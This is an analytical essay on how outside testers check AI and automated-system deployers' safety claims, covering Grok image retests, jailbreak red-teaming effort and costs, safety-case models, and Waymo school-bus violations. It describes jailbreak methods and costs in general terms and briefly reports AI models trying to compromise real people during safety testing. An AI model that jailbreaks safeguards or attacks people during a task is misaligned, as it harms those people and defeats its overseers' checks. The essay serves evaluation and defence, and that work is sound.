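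AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This is limited evidence about the restrictions, because outsiders can normally see conversations on the standalone product only when users share a link, and people may be more likely to share some kinds of image than others. xAI had also deliberately offered adult content since the previous summer, and much of the content may not have shown real people. AI Forensics did identify deepfakes of political figures and images of people it suspected were minors, which it passed to the French authorities. Such images are serious however rare they are, but the 2,000 conversations cannot show what share of Grok's output broke the new rules, or how much of the material was older than the rules.

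Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* comes closer to a proper retest. Nine reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which carried the story, gives the counts:

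| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined. This rules out the excuse that no current system could have recognised the requests.

Reuters could not determine whether the second rate was lower because the product had changed or because of randomness. It was right to be cautious, because a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two rounds are treated as separate samples. Some prompts were also follow-ups to earlier ones, which further weakens the evidence of a change. If the reporters had sent all 55 original prompts again, they could have counted how many results changed in each direction.

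The second round is also more useful because its images were made two weeks later, when X could no longer argue that it was still updating the product. The first round began on the day the companies say they extended the restrictions, so X could have made that argument about some of the 45 images.

The counts also depend on how the tester scores attempts that don't produce the requested image. Grok did not produce what the reporters asked for in 24 of the 98 attempts, but in only seven of those did it return a message describing the request as inappropriate. The other 17 included generic errors, no response and pictures of different people. The failure rate over both rounds is 76% if those 17 count as successful safeguards and 91% if the tester leaves them out. Both rates are far too high for a restriction meant to prevent such images.

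Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that Grok refused when Euronews tried a single prompt on 20 January, and that its answer described xAI's new blocks. This only appears to contradict Reuters' results, since a single refusal is unsurprising with a failure rate like the one Reuters found. A chatbot's description of its own restrictions is also not evidence that they work, because it comes from the model being tested.

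xAI answered both Reuters and Euronews with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company told Reuters what, if anything, had changed between the two rounds. They gave fuller answers to the Canadian regulator. In March, X claimed that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that X had not said what total it had halved, and that xAI had supplied no figures at all showing whether its measures worked on the standalone product.

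X claimed a smaller improvement than AI Forensics, which found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell by more than four fifths on the public account. The two measure different things, and X was running extra sweeps for violations at the time, which would tend to raise its count. Without X's total and method, outsiders can't tell whether X understated its improvement or was describing a wider problem.

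In June the Canadian regulator concluded that the companies had broken privacy law and had not yet demonstrated that their safeguards were effective. The regulator relied on the companies' submissions and public sources and did not report a new test of its own, so its conclusion about the safeguards does not establish how Grok behaved in June. The companies disagreed with the conclusions and declined to suspend the image tool, but they agreed to quarterly reports with supporting figures and annual audits by an independent third party covering all three surfaces. These could supply the evidence that was missing in the January dispute.

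Other evidence from June is harder to use. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that explicit material was still available on Grok. If a company blocks new images but leaves old ones online, it has failed at removal, though its restriction on generating images may be working. A tester needs to know when each image was generated to judge whether that restriction failed too.

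On 15 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called the January measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open (Ofcom, 2026). By October, when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had reached no finding. It cannot investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. Ofcom nevertheless credits xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with blocking images of real people in revealing clothing in standalone Grok in January. Given the outside tests, those blocks either arrived late or did not work reliably in their first weeks.

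The European Commission opened a case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The case was still undecided in December, when Vergnolle (2026) observed in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Outside tests of Grok therefore can't be compared with those reports, however the Commission rules.

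### "You tested an old version"

xAI dismissed its testers, but companies more often say that the results are out of date. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful online content, received this answer in 2026 after it and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots. The testers posed as teenagers who were planning violence, and eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped. The testing took place in late 2025 and the results came out in March. Google and OpenAI responded that they had introduced newer models since.

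This reply is sound if the dispute is about how safe the product is now and the new version has replaced the old one for everyone. The company should name both versions and give the date of the change. If free users still get the old model, or other companies' apps still run on it, the tester examined a model that people still use.

Even if the reply is sound, the original result still holds for the period of the test. Teenagers who used the chatbots in late 2025 got the versions that CCDH tested, and if a company was saying at the time that its safeguards worked, the test is evidence against that statement. Testing, scoring, asking for comment and publishing can easily take three or four months, and the large companies release new models about that often, so they could give the same reply to nearly every careful report.

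A newer model is not necessarily safer. The company is in effect predicting that the new version would do better on the same test, and the tester can check this by repeating the test. A rerun takes much less work than the first test because the prompts and scoring rule are already written. The tester sends the original prompts and the secret ones to the new version from the same kinds of account, mixes the old and new answers together, and has people score them blind. If the company keeps the old version available for a week, the tester can run both side by side, which also rules out drift in the scoring.

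If harmful answers have largely disappeared, including those to the secret prompts, the company was right about its current product, and the tester should say so as prominently as it reported the failures. If harmful answers persist, the difference in version does not explain the failures. The tester can avoid much of the argument by asking before publication whether the product has changed and, if it has, rerunning at least part of the test.

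### Testing a channel for reporting harm

A form for reporting harmful answers is also a safety measure, and outsiders can test it by using it. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. On 16 September 2025, the researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, using software that made them appear to be in Ireland. They held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses individually and monitored the account's inbox for two weeks.

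OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply did not identify which of the 20 reports it concerned, address the harmful answer, or offer a next step.

This result would be a poor one for a child who had reported something frightening, and it is good evidence that the channel did not keep that user informed. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI ignored the reports, because staff may have acted on them without writing back, or replied after the two weeks. All 20 reports came from one account and two conversations at about the same time, so the company may have handled them as a single complaint. If so, "19 out of 20" overstates the number of separate failures. The test also cannot measure how often ChatGPT gives children harmful answers, because the researchers picked the worst responses and sometimes used a pretext to get answers the chatbot would not readily give.

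In a stronger version, the tester would send one report from each of 20 unrelated accounts over several weeks, mixed with some reports of harmless answers to see whether the company tells them apart. The tester would also repeat the reported conversations a month later. Replies to the reports show whether the company communicates with users, but only a change in the product's answers would suggest that anyone used the reports to make it safer.

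### When testers see something that users do not

A retest is informative only if the tester gets the same product as the public. Two cases involving Meta, one with a special model and the other with a search tool, show how this condition can fail.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two unnamed chatbots' answers. The version that ranked second there was an experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena later tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said that it routinely tries out custom variants. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its own rules.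 Nobody had faked any votes, but the high ranking didn't apply to the released model. The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but a safety test would be misleading in the same way if it were run on a different version from the one released.

The other case concerns Meta's advertising library, a public database that regulators and journalists can search for advertisements on its platforms. In December 2025 Reuters reported, from internal company documents, that Meta had worked out which terms and celebrity names people in Japan were using to search the library for scams. Staff then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found, to make scams harder for regulators and journalists to find. Meta disputed that this was misleading. Its spokesman said that fewer scam advertisements in the library means fewer on the platforms.

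Deleting the advertisements did protect people from those particular scams, but it also made the search unreliable as a measurement. Suppose the library holds 1,000 scam advertisements, 300 of which match the names that regulators usually search for. If the company deletes those 300, it has cut scams by 30%, but a regulator who repeats the usual searches will find none and may conclude that the problem has gone.

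Testers can guard against this by changing what they search for. In the invented example, a regulator that also searched for unusual terms, chosen at random and never published, would still find some of the other 700. It could also ask volunteers to save the advertisements in their feeds, then check how many of the scams in that collection its usual searches would have found. Someone testing a model can similarly send the same prompts through an account the company knows is the tester's and through several it does not. If the known account gets clearly safer answers, the tester should report the results from the others and ask the company to explain the difference.

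## Testing the measure against determined adversaries

Resending the same prompts is a fair way to test a fix for ordinary users, but a poor way to test a measure against deliberate misuse, because people who badly want a forbidden answer adapt. They learn from each refusal, try something else and keep whatever works, which a fixed set of prompts can't reproduce. A deployer can therefore score almost perfectly on its test set even though a patient attacker gets through in an afternoon. It is more informative to find out how many hours or how much money it takes to defeat the measure, and how many would-be misusers would go to that effort.

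OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its rules.) This is a large improvement on those prompts, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and anyone who finds one can use it again.

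Besides using this score, OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and runs new rounds of automated attacks that can find new ones. For the previous generation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 processor-hours of automated searching for jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single processor. That total measures the effort spent searching, but to judge the safeguards, a reader also needs to know how often the search succeeded and how much work each success took.

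In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. These were mainly research defences, so the gap does not show how far any deployed product's safeguards fall short of the company's claims.

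### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get past a safety measure, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1% per attempt, which matches the rule of thumb of 3/n for n attempts without a success.

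An attacker can try more than once, though. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

or more than 99%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound. At 0.1% per attempt, 500 attempts would succeed 39% of the time, and at zero they would never succeed. The 300 failures are compatible with all of these rates. To show that someone who tries 500 times has at most a 5% chance, the red team would need about 29,000 failures in a row.

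Even these figures are too precise, because real attempts are not independent. Testers tend to try many versions of the same idea. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas in thirty wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the team ran only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% per idea. Later attempts are also more likely to succeed as attackers learn from their failures, but less likely if the deployer bans their accounts or patches the weakness. After one success, the next attempt will probably work too, until the deployer notices.

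When testers find no way past a safety measure, the result is hard to interpret unless they state how many people took part, how long they worked, what they spent, how varied their approaches were and what they knew about the system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models, tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, costing less than an estimated $14,000.

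Such a jailbreak may still exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings are compatible, since other people may have spent more or tried something that FAR.AI did not. An attacker who wants only a single answer can also use a narrower jailbreak, which may cost less to find.

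### A safety case based on effort

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case follows the AI Security Institute's five steps and uses a red team's hours as evidence in an argument about the risk from novices who misuse an assistant.

To start the test, experts on the threat write a representative set of the harmful requests that a novice would need answered along a particular route to harm. This is hard if there are many routes. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer could then choose tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. They reason that people who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give.

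For each member of the red team, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. These effort curves are meant to be cautious, because testers can begin with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers can also use any resource a novice could get, including jailbreaks that other people have published or sold.

During the test, the developer patches weaknesses every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. Experts have judged that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. Without the three-answer rule, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next daily patch, which a real novice would have no reason to do.

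Account bans get a separate assessment. If the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be more erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. A different team estimates that time by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot use. For instance, if a tester worked for 10 hours and would have lost six accounts, each taking three hours to replace, the total effort would be 28 hours.

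The developer then puts the effort into its uplift model, which allows for how long novices persist. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them per day. With an unprotected assistant this takes r/Q days. If getting round the safeguards takes an additional time E(r), then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The safeguards delay the novice's progress but don't change how useful the answers are. The expected harm per year is

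R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm from a success, and f(t) describes how the time that novices are willing to spend is distributed.

The developer estimates how much releasing the assistant would increase this figure, and does not release it if the increase exceeds a risk threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold because novices need time to finish their attempts, so a developer that responds within a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if a few answers could lead to serious harm within days, a problem they leave open.

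The argument needs quite a few assumptions, including these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The requests represent what misusers would ask for | The experts overlook a route to harm that the safeguards cover badly |
| The assistant and its safeguards work in the test as they do in use | The developer changes the product, or the model behaves differently when tested |
| Testers are more skilled than novices, and as well equipped and motivated | Bored testers give up early, which makes the safeguards look stronger |
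| Attempts are independent, and their number per year is fixed | One published jailbreak helps many novices at once and attracts others |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Its help also encourages people who would not otherwise have tried |
| No novice succeeds in less than two weeks | A faster route to harm appears |
| The developer keeps the safeguards in place | It weakens them because they annoy customers |

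Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risk model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose inputs that make the estimate cautious. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. The model is mainly useful in a dispute because a critic who rejects its conclusion can identify which input is wrong and calculate how much correcting it would change the result.

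### When two estimates of the effort differ

In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse an assistant. Of these, 40% would keep trying for more than 10 hours, and 10% for more than 50. The deployer's red team concludes that the safeguards take 50 hours to defeat, while an outside team concludes that they take 10.

If the deployer's estimate of 50 hours' effort is right, 100 people get through, compared with 400 if the outside assessors' estimate of 10 hours is right. The effort estimates differ fivefold but the number who get through differs fourfold, because that difference depends on how many people give up between 10 and 50 hours. If 40% persisted beyond 10 hours and 38% beyond 50, the number getting through would barely change, from 400 to 380. Nobody has good data on how long real misusers persist.

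Both teams may also have measured correctly but reported different things, perhaps the deployer its typical tester's time and the outsiders their fastest. If every misuser has to find a separate way through, the whole range of times matters, and the fastest alone would exaggerate the risk. The fastest time matters most when misusers share what they find. If one person succeeds after 10 hours and publishes a method that others can apply in half an hour, nearly all of the 1,000 could get through until the deployer patches the weakness. Both teams' estimates of the time needed would then be far too high for everyone after the first person. The teams should therefore report every tester's time, including those who failed, and how long a newcomer takes to repeat a successful attack.

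### Who does the attacking

Four kinds of red team are common, and their typical strengths differ:

| | Skill | Time | Incentive | Knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Expert in the company's own defences, but may share their designers' blind spots | Months, before and after launch | Salary, and often shares in a company that wants to launch | Full |
| Contracted team | Chosen for experience in defeating safeguards | Usually the days or weeks the contract covers | A fee, sometimes with a bonus for success | Whatever the company provides |
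| Bounty participants | Very mixed, with more varied ideas | As long as they choose to work unpaid | Payment only for success | Usually little more than the public has |
| Government institute | Specialists in attacks and in the harm itself | Often limited by the launch date | A public duty, but also a wish to keep its access | Potentially extensive, if the company cooperates |

An internal team can spend the most time looking for ways to defeat the measure, but finding none is weak evidence that the measure works if a delayed launch would cost the team's members money. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers hold no shares in the developer. They also recommend paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the measured risk, and dropping those who perform much worse than the others. This keeps contractors motivated, but the developer has to avoid dropping someone whose unusual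 approach has not yet produced results.

A bounty's incentives are simpler because it pays only people who find a weakness. But an unclaimed reward may mean that the safeguards are strong, that the reward is too small, or that few capable people tried. A company can make this result more informative by publishing the size of the reward, the number of participants and an estimate of their hours. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, so the market price gives another measure of how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Outsiders who find a weakness without joining a programme also need a way to report it, and AI Frontiers argues that companies must provide better channels for this.

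Government institutes can know more about the system than an outside attacker would. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during testing. This helps an institute get more done in its limited time and find out which layer is weak. However, it may then need fewer hours than a real attacker would, and if the company has turned off account bans, someone has to add the time an attacker would have lost to them.

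A deployer with a serious misuse risk would do well to use several kinds of team, since no single kind covers everything. A team with full knowledge is best for finding weaknesses quickly. To estimate the resources an outsider would need, the deployer also needs testers who start with only public information and face all of the protections, including bans.

### The AI Security Institute's trend

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides the best-known public figures on the effort needed to jailbreak AI systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some systems took much longer than others. In tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The UK government presented this in its press release as "a roughly 40-fold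 improvement" between model generations.

The ratio is right, but it comes from only two tests, which involved different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but not the time someone else spent discovering it. The seven hours included developing a new attack. The difference is still real for an attacker, since anyone could have used the public weakness against the older system. But the two tests don't show that AI products in general became 40 times harder to misuse in six months.

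The same report shows how uneven protection is:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| The same model, non-biological and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can remove its protections and the developer cannot patch their copies. Within a single model, protections hold up better against some kinds of misuse than others, partly because companies build some of their monitors for only one kind. A company can therefore truthfully report that its biology safeguards took hours to break, even if safeguards in other areas of the same product can be broken in minutes.

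More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a comparison of models from several providers, the institute found that general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, attributes the improvement to engineering investment instead. A company therefore can't assume its next model will be safer against misuse just because it is more capable.

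The newest figure comes from the institute's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to The Decoder, the bypass that worked on all of OpenAI's harmful cyber requests took six hours to develop. That is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but the product and the type of misuse were both different, so the difference does not show that safeguards got worse. If anything, six hours for cyber misuse is a sign that some companies had extended strong protection beyond biology, where earlier tests had found most of the progress.

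OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the updated ones may be much stronger.

The AI Security Institute had listed no second trends report by late October 2026, so there is no newer comparison across systems. In February it announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As automation improves, expert hours will become a less useful measure of effort, because attackers may be able to replace most of them with computing time. Future tests will need to report money as well as hours, as FAR.AI's do.

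### Whether expert testers overstate the risk

Companies can reasonably object that these testers are much better at attacking AI systems than ordinary misusers. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies says of the job, "We try really hard to get the answers out." The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It also notes that a model's compliance may not indicate the risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

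This objection is strong when it concerns discovering a jailbreak. A jailbreak that took six hours of expert work is not evidence that a beginner could find one in six hours, or at all, and a critic who presents it that way is exaggerating.

It is much weaker for the use of a jailbreak that someone else has discovered. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that is automatic or trivial for a person to apply, and point out that people with no harmful intentions may find and share one that novices then use. Some products can be jailbroken without any expert discovery. The institute found that widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and an AI Frontiers article reports that research by one of its authors used simple, public methods to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Experts can also underestimate the risk, because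 a few people working for several hours may miss what thousands of users find over several months.

A deployer could test the objection by recruiting novices, giving them ordinary accounts and asking them to get harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests past the safeguards. One group would have to find its own method, and another would receive a jailbreak that experts had found. Suppose nobody in the first group succeeds within 50 hours, but the second group succeeds in 20 minutes. The deployer would be right that few novices could discover an attack, but its safeguards would then depend on keeping successful attacks out of circulation and patching them quickly. The time between a jailbreak's publication and a working patch would matter more than the experts' six hours, and the traces that real attackers leave could help show how many people used the jailbreak in the meantime.

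## Looking for the harm in records the deployer does not control

Testers can find out how a product behaves and how much work it takes to misuse it, but not how often people are harmed. Records of harm often sit outside the deploying organisation. Victims go to the police or a hotline, bystanders film what happened, insurers pay claims, regulators collect complaints, and other platforms find the same offender among their own users. These records are useful in a dispute because they do not depend on the deployer's detector, so they do not show a false drop in harm when fraudsters learn wording that the detector misses.

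### Faults in outside records

Outside records matter most where testing is hardest. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that prompting a model for sexual images of children is illegal in the United States, so developers either test with harmless stand-ins or don't test at all. They report that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American hotline, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material connected with child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024.

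The harm may not have grown sixtyfold. US law requires AI companies to report such material when they find it, so a company that starts scanning its systems can raise the hotline's total even if no one commits a new offence. Some of the hotline's reports may therefore come from the deployers' own detectors, and anyone using the total to check a deployer has to exclude those first.

Many victims never report the harm because they are ashamed, expect no help, or don't know it happened. A survey avoids part of this problem by asking a sample of the whole population, which also provides the denominator that a hotline lacks. Kale and colleagues cite a finding that 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 report having been victims of deepfake nude images. But a teenager can rarely tell which company's product made the picture. A hotline can count how many images came from a deployer's product if the deployer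 marks them so that others can trace them. Without such marks, the deployer can truthfully say that nobody has traced any such image to it, even if its product made some.

Duplicates can inflate the count, since one fraud may appear in a bank's records, a police report and a complaint to a regulator. Even a careful count can be misread. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions in which two AI models tried to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July 2026. The institute's researchers said that all 19 came from a few connected behaviours, so calling them 19 separate cases would be an exaggeration.

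### Waymo and Austin's school buses

A dispute over driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, shows that outside records can add a lot of information but are hard to turn into a rate. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, sometimes failed to stop.

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags footage of possible offences, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter it, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation, as an officer explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This process doesn't rely on Waymo to notice its own mistakes. The software may miss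 offences, but a person reviews each case it flags before it counts. The district has some financial interest because it fines offenders, though at $300 a ticket, two dozen violations would bring in only $7,200.

Waymo did find the problem in its own data. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and as a result a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus. Because Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses, the car could then drive on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

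Accounts of the dispute differ on when Waymo told the district that it had solved the problem. Some put this in mid-November, when the company finished installing the fix, but a letter in the federal file supports an earlier date. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), dated 20 November, the district's lawyers write that Waymo's letter of 5 November, the day installation began, had reassured the district that "certain software updates were in place to resolve the issue". By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after the assurance.

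| Period | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November, before the assurance | 14 |
| After the assurance, with installation still under way | 5 |
| After installation ended on 17 November, to mid-January | 5 |
| Total | 24 |

Some of the cars in the middle five violations may still have had the old software. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) dates the footage of all 19 violations to between 19 August and 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars. Hoodline is an AI-assisted local news site, but Waymo's filing also gives 14 November as the date of the last citation it connected with the fault. The district's lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The five violations are good evidence that the updates were not working as quickly as required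 and that Waymo's assurance was premature, but weak evidence about whether the fix itself worked.

The last five incidents, on 1, 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, are much better evidence because every affected car had the new software by then. So at least some cars still passed stopped buses after the fix. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, required no further work because it formally recorded a fix that the cars already had.

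One reason could be that the fix addressed only one cause. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by then. The other seven may have had different causes, or Waymo may not have received a citation for each. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Atlanta's schools have also counted nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts months before the faulty release.

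### Whether Waymo improved

In January Waymo said it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update" (The Independent, *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). Waymo gave no figures, but the district's records allow a rough check.

Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. From 18 November to 14 January, just over eight weeks, it recorded five, or 0.6 a week. That is a fall of about 60%, but the period includes the school holidays, when few school buses run. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the rate was about 0.9 per school week and the fall was under 40%. With so few violations, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The US National Transportation Safety Board also lists an incident on 14 January, which would make six. But if Waymo had more cars in Austin by then, the improvement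 per car was greater than these figures suggest. Waymo's claim is plausible, but the camera counts do not establish it.

A fair rate needs to account for how often Waymo's cars in Austin met a stopped bus with its signals on, before and after the fix. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requested part of this in December. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With both, NHTSA could begin to compare versions, though it would still need the number of encounters for each version. The only figure Waymo offered publicly was "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing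 school buses*. That figure covers the whole country and may include buses that were moving.

Waymo also claimed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Whether that is true depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's, and that figure is missing. A district police officer told FOX 7 that the department had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, compared with Waymo's 24. If both totals cover the same months, Waymo accounts for about 0.3% of the violations. That would make it better than the average driver if its cars were 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but worse if they were 0.1%. School Transportation News appears to give 7,000 as a total for a year, in which case Waymo's share over five months would be roughly twice as high.

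The same officer pointed out that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing the numbers directly is unfair to Waymo, because it operates a fleet and most people drive one car. But the point about learning is reasonable. Waymo can install a correction on every car within two weeks, so the district could expect fewer repeat violations from its fleet than from the same number of separate drivers.

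The district could produce a better comparison without Waymo's help. It could select bus stops at random, keep all the footage from them, and count how many Waymo cars and other vehicles stopped or drove past. Counting the drivers who obeyed the law would take time, since the district's current system is designed to find those who didn't, but it would provide the totals needed to calculate a violation rate for each group.

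Outside footage can also correct a deployer's description of individual cases. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that Waymo said its records showed its cars proceeding cautiously when no one was present. Yet the district described footage of a student still in the road and a later video of students boarding. The Independent reports that children were visible in seven of 22 videos. Waymo's statement may therefore be accurate for many of the cases, but it cannot be accurate for all of them.

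No one reported a collision in any of the Austin cases, so an insurer's records would probably contain none of them. The cameras record a dangerous behaviour that precedes the harm, which is useful because collisions are rare and waiting for enough of them to measure would mean waiting for children to be hurt.

### A wrong answer from a remote human

A test of the software alone would probably have missed how the violation of 12 January happened. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered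 "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

The November fix was meant to stop the car from treating itself as an obstruction and moving off, and nothing in this account suggests that the car did so this time. Waymo's engineers could fairly say that the software stopped, asked for help and followed the answer. But the result would have been the same for a child crossing the road. The district had asked for cars that obey the law around school buses, so the relevant safety measure includes the agent, the video the agent saw, the wording of the question, and any check the car made before acting on the answer.

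This also limits what the two sides could learn from a test they held in early December. According to School Transportation News, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. A session like that can show whether the sensors recognise different light patterns, but it is unlikely to show how often a remote agent gives the wrong answer to a live request. The district recorded more violations after the test. NHTSA was right to ask Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and to provide video of any remote involvement in each incident.

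One agent's mistake does not show that remote assistance caused the other violations. Investigators would need to know how often cars request help near buses, how often agents answer wrongly, and how often a car would have stayed stopped if it had received no answer. If the agents are usually right, removing them could increase violations.

### The investigations so far

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a single incident in Atlanta. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's vehicles drove about two million miles a week. Footage from the Austin cameras soon showed such incidents. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

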